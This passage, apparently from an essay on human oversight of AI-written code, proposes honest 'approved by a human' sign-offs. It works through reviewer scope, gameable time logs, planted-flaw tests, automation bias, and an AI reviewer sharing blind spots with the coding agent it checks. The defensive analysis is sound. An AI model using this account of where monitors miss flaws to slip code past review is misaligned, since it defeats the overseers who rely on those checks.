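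None of these experiments tested a narrower claim, but one might strengthen the approver's feeling of accountability, because they would answer for a particular question about particular files. Many psychologists also prefer to hold people accountable for how they make a decision rather than for its outcome, since fear of a bad result can make people think less carefully. The main danger is that approvers will choose an easy scope. An organisation can limit this by setting a minimum scope, such as requiring a person to read any code that handles passwords.

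Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it. GitHub has a mild version of this problem, because reviewers must write something to request changes but not to approve. Requiring a short statement with each approval would reduce the difference in effort.

Besides finding flaws, ordinary review teaches colleagues how the code works, so they can take it over when its author leaves. This matters even more if the author is an AI, because the reviewer may then be the only person who understands the change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites randomised experiments in which using AI to learn a new programming library impaired developers' understanding and their ability to read and debug code. Approvers learn how the code works only if they read it, though. This learning is a good reason to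 keep reviews that find few flaws, but a sign-off still shouldn't exaggerate how much the reviewer checked.

Reviewers could game time logs and coverage figures by leaving a file open over lunch or marking every file as viewed, so a long recorded time proves little. Short times can still expose careless reviews, since nobody can read 1,200 lines carefully in two minutes. Rewarding long reading times would encourage gaming, so managers should mainly use the logs to find impossible approvals, as the inspector with a calculator did for cervical smears. Planted flaws are harder to game, because the reviewer has to find them.

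Even honest approvers may misreport what they examined. When pilots in the study by Mosier and colleagues described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Having the review tool log files as the reviewer opens them is therefore safer than asking the reviewer afterwards.

Finally, automated checks may provide most of the assurance. Ghanem describes a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which autonomous systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%). Anthropic's classifier also did far better than human testers on dangerous commands. If machines did most of the checking, the claim should name them, because "approved by a human" wrongly implies that a person did it.

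A sign-off should also describe what the machines covered, because automation bias can keep a human approver from noticing flaws the machines missed. In *Automation*, Skitka reports an experiment in which 80 students had to respond to 100 events in a simulated cockpit. Half of them had an aid that announced all but six of the events. Students with the aid did better overall, averaging 89 correct responses against 84. But they missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six. The researchers had told the students with the aid that it was fallible, and those students even underestimated its reliability.

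Two AI systems can also share blind spots. Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the checker's miss rate on flaws made by the AI it checks by its miss rate on flaws from an independent source. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 20% of independently planted flaws but 50% of those made by the coding agent it reviews. The ratio is 2.5, and a test with planted flaws would make the reviewer look much better at checking that agent's code than it is. Rule-based analysers and mathematical proofs can avoid the shared blind spots for the kinds of flaw they cover. But a program can pass all these checks and still do the wrong thing if its specification is wrong. Ghanem leaves people with authority over the specification, accountability, and the power to halt the system.

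### Rewriting "approved by a human"

Suppose a coding agent writes a 1,200-line change across 14 files that lets a company's customers download their invoices. Ingrid Holm, an engineer, approves it after 75 minutes, and the company describes the change as "approved by a human". To read the whole change in that time, she would have had to read 960 lines an hour, nearly double the fastest limit from inspection research.

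Holm actually spent all 75 minutes on the three files that control who can see an invoice. They contain 250 lines, so she read them at 200 lines an hour. A more informative statement would be:

> Ingrid Holm spent 75 minutes reading 250 of the 1,200 changed lines, in the three files that control access to invoices, to check whether customers could download other people's invoices. She found one way they could and checked the agent's correction. She finished before looking at the AI reviewer's comments. The change could not be merged without her approval. All 212 automated tests passed on this version, including 40 that the coding agent wrote. A rule-based analyser scanned all 14 files for known insecure patterns. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the coding agent read all 1,200 lines and has no unresolved objections. No person read the code that formats the invoices (450 lines), the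 new tests (380 lines) or the settings (120 lines). No person or tool examined the source code of the new PDF package or tested a download of more than 1,000 invoices.

The sentence about merging matters because a review may be only advisory. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes a review that can stop the work from one that records a rejection but lets the work go ahead. If Holm had been unable to stop the merge, she would have lacked causal power, however carefully she read.

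Jarmak also points out that a reviewer may see a compact change and passing tests without seeing the riskiest decisions behind them. The agent's choice of PDF package could be one of those decisions. The statement mentions the package, but Holm could easily have overlooked it. A list of what nobody examined can include only the gaps its writer knows about.

Holm was well placed to oversee access to invoices under the conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues. She could block the change, had read the relevant code and had not exceeded the 60 to 90 minutes for which reviewers can usually concentrate. She had no such knowledge of the formatting code. "Effective oversight" would therefore fairly describe her work on invoice access, but not her approval of the whole change.

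The statement takes time to write. Review software could fill in the file names, line counts and test results, which might leave Holm with three minutes of writing. A team that handles 40 changes a week would then spend two hours a week on statements, enough time to read 400 lines of code at the benchmark rate. One sentence is enough for a small change, such as a 20-line change that someone has read in full.

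Candour has other drawbacks. After a failure, a lawyer could cite the 950 unread lines against the company, and an attacker could use a public version to decide where to look. The company might therefore keep the full statement internal and tell customers: "AI wrote this feature. An engineer checked who can see your invoices. We relied on automated checks for the rest." This helps an attacker less without suggesting that a person read everything. But a competitor that advertises "human-approved" software may sound safer even if it checks less, which is a reason for an industry body or regulator to set common wording, as accountants' professional standards do.

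With the full statement, a second reviewer could go straight to the 950 lines that no person had read, which would take 4 hours 45 minutes at the benchmark rate. A reviewer with less time could start with the settings, which would take 36 minutes. A large customer with access to the statement would know to try downloading several thousand invoices before relying on the feature.

A manager could use the detection rate for a rough estimate. If the rate is one half, Holm had an even chance of finding any particular flaw in the access code. Her actual chance may be much lower, since reviewers of Chromium OS seldom caught faults in access control. To measure it, the company would have to plant such faults in changes that Holm and her colleagues review, and remove them before release.

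If customers started receiving invoices with the wrong totals, the original wording would suggest that Holm missed the error. The full statement would show that she was checking something else and that no person had read the formatting code. Managers could then ask why the company released 450 lines with only automated checks, and whether it should do so again.

With enough of these statements, the company could also compare the number of defects later found in code that people read with the number found in code that they did not. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes a similar proposal, in which organisations look back at their defects and at how much human and automated review the code had received. A simple comparison could mislead, because reviewers tend to choose the riskiest files. The company could avoid this by choosing some files for human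 review at random.
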